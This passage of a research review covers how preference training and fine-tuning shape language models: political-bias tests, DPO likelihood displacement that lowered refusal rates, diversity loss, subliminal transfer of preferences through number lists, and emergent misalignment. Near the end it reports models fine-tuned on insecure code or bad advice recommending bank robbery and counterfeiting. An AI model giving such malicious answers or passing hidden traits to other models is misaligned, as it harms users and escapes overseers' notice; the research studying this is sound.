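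Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the language models being tested, as the grader and derived the grades from its next-token probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest at 97%.

As a check, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is even-handed depends on whether one compares the answers' tone or their helpfulness, which is Goodman's point about similarity again. A model's score can therefore depend on which of the two its grader weights more.

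*Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) reports that Anthropic concedes there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its previous models in its own test. When a company writes its own pairs and chooses its own grader, a good score mainly shows that the model meets that company's standard.

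Critics also question where the standard comes from. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against what it calls "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* points out that Anthropic's training can reward answers that include lines about respecting traditional values and institutions, and takes this as a sign that the company is aligning Claude with current US political demands. The two sides in each pair are also the two sides of American politics, and a test written in Brazil or India would presumably use different positions.

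As in the toxicity research, two opposed political requests can be an asymmetric counterfactual. Equal depth for both sides seems right on a question of values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. But on a question of fact, the evidence may heavily favour one side, and an honest answer to the request for the other side will then be shorter or carry more warnings. A grader that looks for equal depth and engagement may mark that pair down, and a developer who trains for a high score would teach the model to make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Dorner and colleagues could ask workers which pairs of comments were exceptions. A political test needs the same step, but the judges' own politics would probably influence their answers.

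Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoid this problem by swapping names instead of positions. They object that political questionnaires and similar artificial prompts reveal little about how a model behaves in real work, such as summarising the news. Their audit gives a model a sentence that contains the evidence for the right label, for instance that financial disclosures revealed a politician's undisclosed business ties. It then inserts the names of 984 politicians into that sentence, one at a time. The label should never change, so any systematic change must come from the name.

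A test of 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese found that they favoured left-wing politicians and penalised right-wing ones. Training to follow instructions reduced this bias, but larger models had more of it. The models similarly favoured Western countries and companies, even when asked in Chinese or Russian. GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences, which could have distorted the results. For one large Llama model, however, the scores for each name correlated at 0.88 or more with scores from human-written text, including news and social media posts.

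This design gives a stronger reason to require equal treatment than a pair of opposed arguments does, because the right answer is the same whoever the sentence is about. But the test is narrower, because replacing one politician's name with another's can leave the evidence in a sentence intact, while replacing "raise taxes" with "cut taxes" usually changes what the evidence supports.

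## What preference training does to similar and opposed answers

Preference training pushes a model to favour the answer that someone marked as the better of two. The label does not show how similar the answers are, and they may be nearly identical or opposed. If the model represents them similarly, training can make the preferred answer less likely and sometimes makes its opposite more likely.

### A preference label as a contrast

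Many developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. They usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the labelled pairs directly. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻, its loss is

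loss = −log σ(β × [log (P(y⁺)/P(y⁻)) − log (P_ref(y⁺)/P_ref(y⁻))])

P is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and P_ref is the probability from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The number β is positive, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, point out that this is a contrastive loss. If r(y) stands for β × log (P(y)/P_ref(y)), the formula becomes

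loss = −log [ exp(r(y⁺)) / (exp(r(y⁺)) + exp(r(y⁻))) ]

This loss has the same form as the InfoNCE loss for text embeddings, with the prompt as the anchor, the preferred answer as the positive and the other answer as the only negative.

As with InfoNCE, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 2% and answer B 1%. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. A model that gives them 3% and 0.5% has a loss of 0.64, and so does a model that gives them 0.6% and 0.1%, because A is six times as likely as B in both. In the second model, A has lost more than two thirds of its probability, and the loss doesn't depend on which other answers gained it. The label also doesn't show how much better A is, or in what respect.

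### How "Yes" can gain when "No" beats "Never"

Several research groups noticed that the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer often fall during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

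The cause is easiest to see when each answer is a single token. The logarithm of P(y⁺)/P(y⁻) is then h · (u(y⁺) − u(y⁻)), where h is the final internal state and u gives a token's unembedding. To widen the gap, a training step moves h along the difference between the two unembeddings. If the step has size η, the score of any token z changes by

η × u(z) · (u(y⁺) − u(y⁻))

A token becomes more likely if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise across all tokens. Preference training does not guarantee that the preferred token's score rises the most.

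In an invented example, three tokens have the unembeddings No = (−1, 1), Never = (−1.2, 0) and Yes = (1, 1), and the preference label ranks "No" above "Never". Subtracting Never from No gives (0.2, 1), whose dot product is 0.8 with No, −0.24 with Never and 1.2 with Yes, so "Yes" gains 1.5 times as much as "No". This happens because "No" and "Never" share a strongly negative first number, which carries their negative meaning, and the subtraction nearly cancels it.

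Suppose these are the only tokens, and their initial probabilities are 88%, 2% and 10%. The table shows what happens as h moves by larger and larger multiples of the difference while the unembeddings stay fixed. The loss uses β = 0.1.

| Movement of h | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 1 × | 85% | 0.7% | 14% | 0.64 |
| 3 × | 73% | 0.07% | 27% | 0.55 |
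| 5 × | 54% | under 0.01% | 46% | 0.47 |

The loss improves at every step because "Never" falls much faster than "No". If "No" had been labeled as preferred to "Yes", the difference would have been (−2, 0). One step in that direction would raise "No" to 97% and cut "Yes" to 0.2%, and "Never" would be the only other token to gain.

Training normally changes the unembeddings as well, which helps the preferred token. The same step adds η × |h|² to the score of "No" and subtracts the same amount from the score of "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that if h stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, a preferred token never loses probability. Displacement therefore happens only when the internal state changes and this lowers the preferred token's probability by more than the unembedding changes raise it. In the invented example, the helpful effect would be larger if both were included, so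 the example explains the direction of the harmful effect but not its size, which can only be established by measuring real models.

### Measured cases

Razin and colleagues used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model agrees. They first trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on one prompt and one pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

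| Model | Label | Preferred word | Same meaning, gained | Other meaning, gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | spellings of "yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space | spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | spellings of "yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
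| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | spellings of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall, in Llama-3-8B, was harmless because a user who gets "yes" in lower case gets the same answer. Nobody chose to make spelling variants close, but their closeness preserved the meaning here. The harmful cases came from the pairs of words with nearly the same meaning. Earlier explanations for the effect were limited model capacity, the number of training examples, or the supervised training that usually comes first. The effect appeared with a single prompt and one-word answers, which rules out the number of examples. It also appeared in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

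### Measuring similarity between longer answers

For answers of several tokens, the internal states matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the internal states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

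A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. If H⁺ is (2, 1) and H⁻ is (−1, 2), the score is 0 − 5 = −5. If H⁻ is (4, 2) instead, the score is 10 − 5 = 5.

The second score is high partly because H⁻ is long, and longer answers usually have longer sums. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between internal states of paired answers from the UltraFeedback preference dataset were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred answer tends to raise the score. A length-normalised version divides the first term by the product of the two answers' token counts and the second by the square of the preferred answer's count. If the preferred answer in the last example has two tokens and the dispreferred answer has four, the score becomes 10/8 − 5/4 = 0, which is correct because their average states are identical.

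To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. In all three models, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other measures of similarity failed to predict the losses: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the dot product of the two final internal states. The similarity that matters here depends on the model's own states rather than on the shared words an annotator could notice, so the same labelled pair could be safe for one model and harmful for another.

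### Training a model to refuse, and getting the reverse

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a general reward model picked the winner. After DPO, the share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held back from training.

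The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. A label that ranks one refusal above another is like the label that ranks "No" above "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs in which both answers complied.

Keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusals above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals dropped again when more pairs were kept. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

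This is a harsh test, because the answers in most of the ranked pairs did not differ in the respect that the training targeted. A developer could avoid much of the problem by not labelling such ties. Razin and colleagues do not claim that the harm is common. They note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where many different answers are acceptable and displacement may often be benign.

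### What work since then has confirmed and revised

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same dependence independently, showing that a DPO step can lower the probability of the preferred answer if the two answers are similar. In its plotted run, that probability rose slowly at first and then fell. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that after one training step on a pair, reworded versions of the preferred answer also became more likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. It suggests this spillover as a possible cause of displacement. *Suan* (2026) also finds displacement in preference training for safety, and traces it to the form of the gradients.

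There are now several remedies for the decline in the probability of preferred answers during training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the loss measures the model's distance from the reference model, so that training resists the decline. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a supervised term on the preferred answers largely suppresses the decline, but its experiments don't include a run without the term, so they don't show how large the decline would have been.

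Newer work has mainly revised the advice to discard similar pairs. In contrastive training for search, close but wrong texts are the most useful negatives, and a pair of nearly identical answers can likewise isolate the difference a labeller cares about. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs may hold useful information even if they are unsuitable for a loss that only widens the gap between the two answers. Its method looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, which rules out changes that make both less likely.

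*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them differently. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, its method, MixDPO, did better than either filtering by CHES or adding a supervised term. The comparison also included Cal-DPO, which adjusts the loss to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling, and it scored less than half as well as plain DPO. Keeping that probability up is evidently not enough to improve a model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Displacement may therefore matter less for general use than the number of proposed fixes suggests, but the refusal experiment is still a good reason to check what happens when a model already gives the desired answer.

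### Simulated populations and their concepts

Displacement concerns single pairs, but preference training could also change how much a model's answers vary overall, including its judgements of similarity. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested this by using models to simulate groups of people. They created different "people" by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, or by putting a different text before each question. These texts were descriptions of a person (race, gender, home, age and job), unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, or such sentences with their words scrambled.

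In the first task, 150 simulated people each gave the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and did so twice. For each person, the researchers subtracted the difference between the two answers from the average difference between different people's answers, then divided by √2. The result is near zero if everyone draws from the same range of associations, and large if individuals are consistent but differ from each other. Real people averaged 15.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units on a standard scale of colour difference before the division.

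The second task repeated Marti and colleagues' animal and politician comparisons with 1,800 simulated people. It used the same kind of clustering to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one version of a concept. For people, Murthy and colleagues report probabilities of 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, which are surprisingly low given that Marti and colleagues found at least five variants of every concept. The clustering settings may differ, so it is safer to use these figures as a baseline for comparing models than as facts about people.

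Murthy and colleagues chose five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, one with preference training and one without. Some gave too many unusable answers, which left fewer complete pairs:

| Without preference training | With it | Who supplied the preferences | Colours | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openchat | Starling | AI | kept | kept |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI | kept | kept |
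| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI | kept | kept |
| Tulu | Tulu-DPO | AI | incomplete | kept |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | people | incomplete | incomplete |

No model reached the human figure for colours, and only a few without preference training reached it in the comparisons. Models with preference training were usually about as diverse as their counterparts without it, or less diverse. Across models, preference training was associated with a drop of 0.495 in the colour measure and of 0.079 in the probability of more than one concept. Both drops were statistically significant, but the first is only about 3% of the human figure. The main exception was the Gemma pair, which went against the trend in the comparisons and, at the altered temperatures, in the colour task.

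Two simulated people agreed on a comparison about as often as two real people, or less often, but their disagreements rarely formed groups with a consistent view. Scrambled or unrelated text increased diversity more than descriptions of people did, which also suggests that the variation was noise more than different points of view. People differed more about politicians than about animals, and the models did not reproduce this pattern. For the word "skin", however, a few models gave a wider range of colours than the human participants, who mostly chose light tones.

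The study is weaker evidence about human preference labels than its summary suggests. Llama 2 Chat was the only model trained on such labels, and its partner was dropped from both tasks, so every complete comparison involves preferences supplied by an AI system. Openchat had already had some reinforcement learning before further training produced its "aligned" partner. All the models are small and now old, and the tasks were in English.

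### Newer tests of diversity

Preference training may narrow a model's answers because it can exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose 60% of labels prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. The average DPO loss is lowest when σ(β × the change in log(P(A)/P(B))) equals 0.6, which means that log(P(A)/P(B)) has risen by log(1.5)/β. With β = 0.1 the rise is 4.05, so A becomes 58 times as likely relative to B as before. If the two began level, A ends with 98% of their combined probability. With β = 1 it would end with 60%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the narrowing to how DPO and related methods penalise departures from the reference model. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts so that developers can control diversity separately.

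Recent measurements show large losses of diversity, but much of the loss comes before DPO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter open model Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

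| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | one stage only | 93 |

The Think version was trained on worked reasoning from only two other models, while the Instruct version was trained on a broader mixture. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine at which stage diversity is lost. In a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO even increased diversity slightly. Nearly all of the models that Murthy and colleagues used as their baseline before preference training had already had supervised fine-tuning, so their comparison may have started after the largest loss of diversity.

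*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference training on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. It took ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups per question on average, and the chat version's formed 3.58. The chat version had been through both kinds of training, so the test can't separate their effects.

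Other measures show little or no loss of diversity. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted only differences that matter for the task, and found that preference training of Llama-3.1-8B did not reduce them and sometimes increased them. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), the variety of arguments that models gave for a value stayed about the same after alignment in most cases. These results need not contradict each other, because whether diversity falls depends on which differences between answers are counted.

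The finding that personas add little may also be out of date. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the first ideas from a simulated group covered 8.71 categories by default, and only 4.22 with a newer model. Asking the first model to answer as various ordinary people raised the figure to 14.05, matching groups of real people. A direct update of Murthy and colleagues' result would need to repeat the colour and animal tasks on a current model before and after preference training, which none of these studies does.

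### Likelier answers and moved distances

A model's answers can change without any change in which things it represents as close. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", the probability of "Yes" rose from 10% to 46% while the three unembeddings, and therefore the cosines between them, stayed the same. Murthy and colleagues measured answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the models' internal distances had changed.

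In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified the few directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity varied when it got stuck repeating itself or told users what they wanted to hear. They then trained the model to do more or less of each. On a scale where 1 means the directions are unchanged, the average was 0.94 after preference training with DPO and 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning, or rotations of about 8 and 25 degrees. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised training rewrites a model's internal geometry, while preference training mostly changes how the model uses it.

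But DPO may also have moved the directions less because it changed the behaviour less. On one of the paper's two behaviour scores, the models trained towards and away from flattery scored 0.37 and 0.34 with DPO, and 0.89 and 0.44 with supervised training. The paper maps such directions in 23 models, but its controlled comparison of training methods covers only Llama-3.1-8B and these two behaviours.

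Other studies mostly support this. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) finds that preference training left the arrangement of emotions nearly unchanged in models that already had a clear one, but substantially reorganised it in the very small Gemma-3 1B. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) approximated the effects of preference training by turning a model's existing features up or down. The features that contributed most concerned style and formatting more than honesty, a reminder that labelling one answer "better" doesn't specify in what respect it is better.

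Li and colleagues, however, found that DPO does alter the overall spread of a model's internal states. They measured the effective number of directions the states use,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu family, this number rose steadily during DPO, as one might expect from a contrastive loss, and fell during later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A wider spread must change some distances, though the measure doesn't reveal which. Studdiford and colleagues also saw agreement with human triplet judgements improve after supervised training and DPO in the few model families they could follow by stage.

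In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing both effects on contested values. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to prefer one side, using supervised training on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1. The models soon chose that side by default, including on topics left out of training. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when prompted to.

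Dierking and colleagues then described one side and asked the models only which of the two answers expressed it. On most of the questions where a model could no longer take the other side when instructed, it also failed this test. Few of the failures to follow the instruction were outright refusals. One-sided training had therefore made one answer more likely and also weakened the models' ability to tell the two answers apart by the value each expressed. Further training on only these recognition questions restored much of the ability to answer from either side, while mostly preserving the default set by the first training.

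## Learned closeness that nobody specified

Training on a preference label that ranks "No" above "Never" can also make "Yes" more likely, but all three words are at least answers to the same question. Training can also link unrelated tokens, such as "owl" and "087", and behaviours as different as writing insecure code and recommending a bank robbery, even though no annotator marked either pair as similar.

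### More tokens than dimensions

A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but each unembedding has only a few thousand numbers. In a space with d dimensions, at most d vectors can all be at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, then, only two tokens can be. Take four tokens with made-up unembeddings of length 1:

owl = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), 087 = (0.8, −0.6), 23 = (−0.8, 0.6)

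"Owl" and "cat" are at right angles, so moving the internal state h towards one leaves the other's score unchanged. That uses up both dimensions, and the two numbers have to share directions with the animals. If h starts at zero and moves to (0.8, −0.6), the direction of "087", the probabilities change as follows:

| | owl | cat | 087 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in score | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | −1 |
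| Probability before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability after | 38% | 9% | 46% | 6% |

The step was meant to favour "087", but "owl" gained 13 percentage points. Pointing the four vectors up, down, left and right would prevent such gains, but a fifth token's vector would have to point partly in the same direction as at least one of the others. In general, at most 2d vectors in d dimensions can avoid this overlap. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 8,192 tokens, far fewer than a typical vocabulary contains.

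This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) describes it using a table of log-probabilities with one row per context and one column per token. With d dimensions, the table can have at most d + 1 independent rows, and every other row is a combination of those. If real language needs more, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some contexts. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) measures the effect of this limit by counting the token rankings that no internal state can produce. In the example, each of the six pairs of tokens swaps places twice as h turns through a full circle, so the model can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

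The bottleneck is less restrictive than it may sound. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that with two or more dimensions, a model can still identify the most likely next token and match its probability as closely as one likes. The errors fall on the rest of the distribution. The forced overlaps can also be tiny. For V tokens in d dimensions, the typical cosine (the root mean square over all pairs) must be at least

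√[(V − d) / (d × (V − 1))]

which is about 0.015 for 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. The shortage of dimensions therefore guarantees some overlap between unrelated tokens, but if "owl" is especially close to "087", something in the training made it so.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only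 a few animals.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation based on the softmax bottleneck. They call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. Telling the teacher to love owls raises the probability of "owl" and of numbers entangled with it, such as "087", so those numbers appear slightly more often in the lists. Training the student on the lists makes those numbers more probable, which also raises the probability of "owl".

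To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the numbers with the highest probability as the answer. Then, without any training, they told the model to love one of these numbers. Telling it to love "087" raised "owl" from 1% into the five most likely answers, and telling it to love "23" raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in number lists from a teacher that loved that animal than in other teachers' lists.

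If unlikely numbers transmit the preference, leaving them out should prevent transmission. In GPT-4.1 nano, restricting the teacher to tokens with a probability above 5% cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%. Zur and colleagues conclude that low-probability tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

These experiments measure whether animals and numbers become more likely together. Attributing this to the closeness of their unembeddings is an interpretation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared the cosines between 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens with how strongly a prompt about each number raised the score of each animal. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so closeness in the output table accounts for at most a few per cent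 of the variation. Velmurugan also copied the internal state from one number prompt into another halfway through the layers. In the larger model, the final score for the animal mostly followed the copied state, which means that much of the number's influence was already present well before the model applied the unembeddings. In the smaller model, a copy at the same relative depth had almost no effect. These results concern prompts, and the mechanism in training could be different.

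Closeness between unembeddings can affect how much of a teacher model's preference passes to a student. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a student on the output of a teacher with a favourite digit, and replaced the digit's unembedding with vectors that overlapped to different degrees with neighbouring tokens. With no overlap, none of the preference came through. Across 27 vectors, greater overlap went with a larger rise in the digit's score (rank correlation 0.73). *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* similarly found that this geometry predicted which preferences for answer letters passed most strongly to a student.

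### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W₀,

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 8 have 65,536 together. Full fine-tuning changes all the original weights instead.

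Nief and colleagues trained students at ranks from 1 to 512, usually repeating each experiment with six sets of teacher data, and also tried full fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
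| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The effect generally rose and then fell as rank increased, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8, which may be why they found it for so few animals in the open model.

The effect also depended on text that had nothing to do with animals. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that begins "You are Qwen". At rank 32, the wolf student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Most of the effect remained when the addition was on only at the word "Qwen", but very little remained when it was on at every other token. Training and testing with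 "You are ChatGPT" instead raised the wolf figure to as high as 97.9%, while the owl figure stayed at 1.5% or below.

These results limit what token entanglement can explain. Nief and colleagues froze the input embeddings and unembeddings, so "wolf" was exactly as close to every number at rank 2 as at rank 32. Yet the student named wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2 and in half at rank 32. Closeness in the output table may help a preference pass to the student, but it can't determine whether the preference does so. Simon Schrodi and colleagues had already found that the effect persists when the entangled tokens are removed from the training data.

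It is safer to conclude that subliminal learning depends on which weights training can change than to call it a LoRA artefact. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a stronger effect from training only the input embeddings, without LoRA. This worked even in Llama-3 models, which had shown little subliminal learning under the usual method. Cloud and colleagues also got their most consistent results from OpenAI's training service, which uses an unpublished method. Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is common in commercial services of this kind, so an effect confined to LoRA could still matter in practice.

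A different account places the link in the models' internal states. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average change in the teacher's states when its prompt said it loved an animal. This change is a vector, and training gave the student a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own learned vector removed more than half of its new preference. The vector also helps predict which preferences transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to an untrained Qwen model never made it name the animal, and those four preferences didn't transfer through numbers either.

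On this view, the vector for loving cats also affects which numbers the model writes, and a student that learns to imitate those effects acquires the vector. The effects differ between models, which would explain why the teacher and student usually have to start as the same model. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. They needed an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, but Nief and colleagues got similar results without one. Neither group claims to know exactly why training produces an animal preference when the student could simply learn which numbers are common.

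### From insecure code to unrelated answers

Training can also link whole kinds of behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, so it depended on the context in which the flawed code appeared as well as on the flaws themselves.

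Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong answers in every field produced misalignment, and correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

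Rates of misaligned answers vary with the model, the training data and the test. Edward Turner and colleagues reached 40% in models with as few as 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment more strictly than Betley and colleagues. They counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so a stated wish for more power did not count. Mixing correct answers into the training data reduced the effect. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong in health advice, but only when 75% were wrong in code.

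The change is also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the insecure-code model had a misalignment score of 0.1%. When it was trained on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, the score fell to 0.5%, so good behaviour spread from one field to another as readily as bad behaviour had.

### Looking for what links the behaviours

These tests don't show why training on one behaviour changes another. Wang and colleagues looked for what the behaviours share inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks an internal state down into a few active features from a large set, in this case about 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal states. The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after training on wrong answers and added each one to the original model's states.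 Ten features stood out because adding them caused misalignment and subtracting them from the states of misaligned models reduced it.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the others. Its activity had already risen noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though testing with the 44 prompts detected no misalignment at that level.

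One feature becomes more active after training on either bad code or bad car advice, and changing its strength changes how often the model gives malicious answers. Those are measurements, but the idea that the feature represents a character is an interpretation, based largely on the texts that activate it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from web text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behavior. Some reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to give bad advice mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which supports this explanation.

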